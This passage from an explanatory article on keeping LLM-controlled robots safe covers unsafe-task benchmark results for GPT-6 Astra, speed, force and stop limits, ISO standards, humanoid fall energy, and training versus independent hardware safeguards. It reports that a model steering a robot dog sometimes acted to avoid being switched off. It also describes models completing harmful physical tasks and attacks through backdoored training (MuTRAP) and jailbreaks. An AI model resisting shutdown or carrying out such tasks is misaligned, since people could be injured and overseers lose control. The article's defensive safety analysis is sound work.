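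The unsafe share for GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% to 94% when it reasoned more, perhaps because it then completed more tasks. Some of the "unsafe" tasks only involved offensive drawings, so these figures don't measure the rate of physical danger. All five tests on a real robot arm, one for each task, ended in the harmful outcome.

### Limits outside the model's software

Roboticists have traditionally limited what a robot can do, whatever commands its software sends. Limiting speed is especially important because the energy of a moving body is ½mv², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A 41 kg Unitree G1 carries about 20 joules at one metre per second and about 5 at half that speed. Limits on force reduce the harm when a robot presses against someone or traps a hand.

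A speed limit would have helped in Project Fetch. The team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. Limited to a quarter of that speed, it would have covered 1.25 metres in the same time. A human made the arithmetic mistake, but a speed limit works whether a person or a model gives the command.

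A limit is independent only if the model cannot change it. The joint setting in Sun and Zhang's test was stored in an ordinary file, so an attacker who can lower such a limit might also be able to raise it. A stop button that works through the robot's main computer has the same weakness.

A safety-rated stop avoids this by using separate hardware. Typically, the button or a sensor opens two circuits, and opening either one cuts the power that turns the motors, so one broken wire or stuck switch doesn't prevent the stop. No command from the language model can close the circuits again. A model steering a robot dog has sometimes acted to avoid being switched off, which is another reason to keep the stop outside the model's control.

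ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop that a person can press and a protective stop that safety equipment, such as a light curtain, can trigger. It also specifies how reliable the safety functions must be. The 2025 edition incorporated a separate document's rules on contact between people and robots, including limits on force and pressure, and added cybersecurity requirements where a breach could affect safety. The standard was written mainly for robot arms and does not cover household robots.

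### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely without power because brakes lock its joints. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its legs to stay upright, so if the power goes off, its knees give way or it topples over.

The fall can be more dangerous than the movement it was meant to stop. Suppose the centre of a 41 kg robot's mass drops by half a metre. Gravity then releases

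41 × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 200 joules,

about ten times the energy the robot has when walking at one metre per second. Some humanoids weigh more than twice as much. Popular Science reports that the German company Neura Robotics is designing its robots to collapse in on themselves if they lose their balance, so that they do not topple onto somebody nearby.

A gentler method is for the robot to sit or kneel before the power goes off. But if the main computer controls the kneeling, an intruder could prevent it. A small separate controller could lower the robot instead, with a timer that cuts the power after a few seconds even if the robot is still standing. This safety equipment would be more complicated than a simple switch because it has to sense the robot's posture and briefly keep it balanced. In 2025, ISO was still working on ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for robots that need to balance.

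### Better training or independent hardware

One view is that developers should train models to refuse harmful acts with a robot as reliably as they do in chat. There is good evidence that models already have much of the necessary knowledge. In Grover's test, GPT-6 Astra explained the danger of a knife among toys as soon as somebody asked. Only something that understands the situation can recognise such a danger. The arm's limits on speed and range did not prevent the harm, because a robot can put a knife in a basket slowly and smoothly.

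But training offers little protection if an attacker controls part of the training process, as in MuTRAP, or bypasses the model through a wireless flaw. Greater capability may also increase the risk for a while, if models get better at finishing tasks before they get better at recognising which ones to refuse.

The opposite view is that people can rely only on hardware limits that work even when the model is wrong. Barez argues for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and for a physical emergency brake. These would help whether the cause was a backdoor, a jailbreak, a hijacker or an ordinary mistake, so they protect people better from being hit or crushed.

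They work less well when a useful task and a harmful one require the same movement. The force that cuts an apple is also enough to injure a hand, so a force limit that made MuTRAP's robot safe would also have made it useless for cutting fruit. A sensor that stopped the knife whenever a hand was near could have made the robot safe and still let it cut fruit. Care robots are even harder to make safe, because they have to touch people. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, found that safeguards on models that generate forceful movements reduced both helpful and harmful contact with the human body.

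Several researchers therefore recommend protection at more than one level. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for safeguards that are separate from the model. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) propose RoboGuard in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. RoboGuard has a trusted language model turn general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings, then uses formal logic to remove actions that break those rules. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) also calls for layered safeguards that take account of the situation.

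A robot that works near people should have the independent stop and limits first, because only they still work after an attacker has taken over the software. It also needs a check on the task itself, the only one of these measures likely to detect a danger such as chocolate in a cat's bowl. Asking the model once, before the first movement, whether the task is safe adds so little work that makers have no good reason to leave it out, even though it will miss some dangers.
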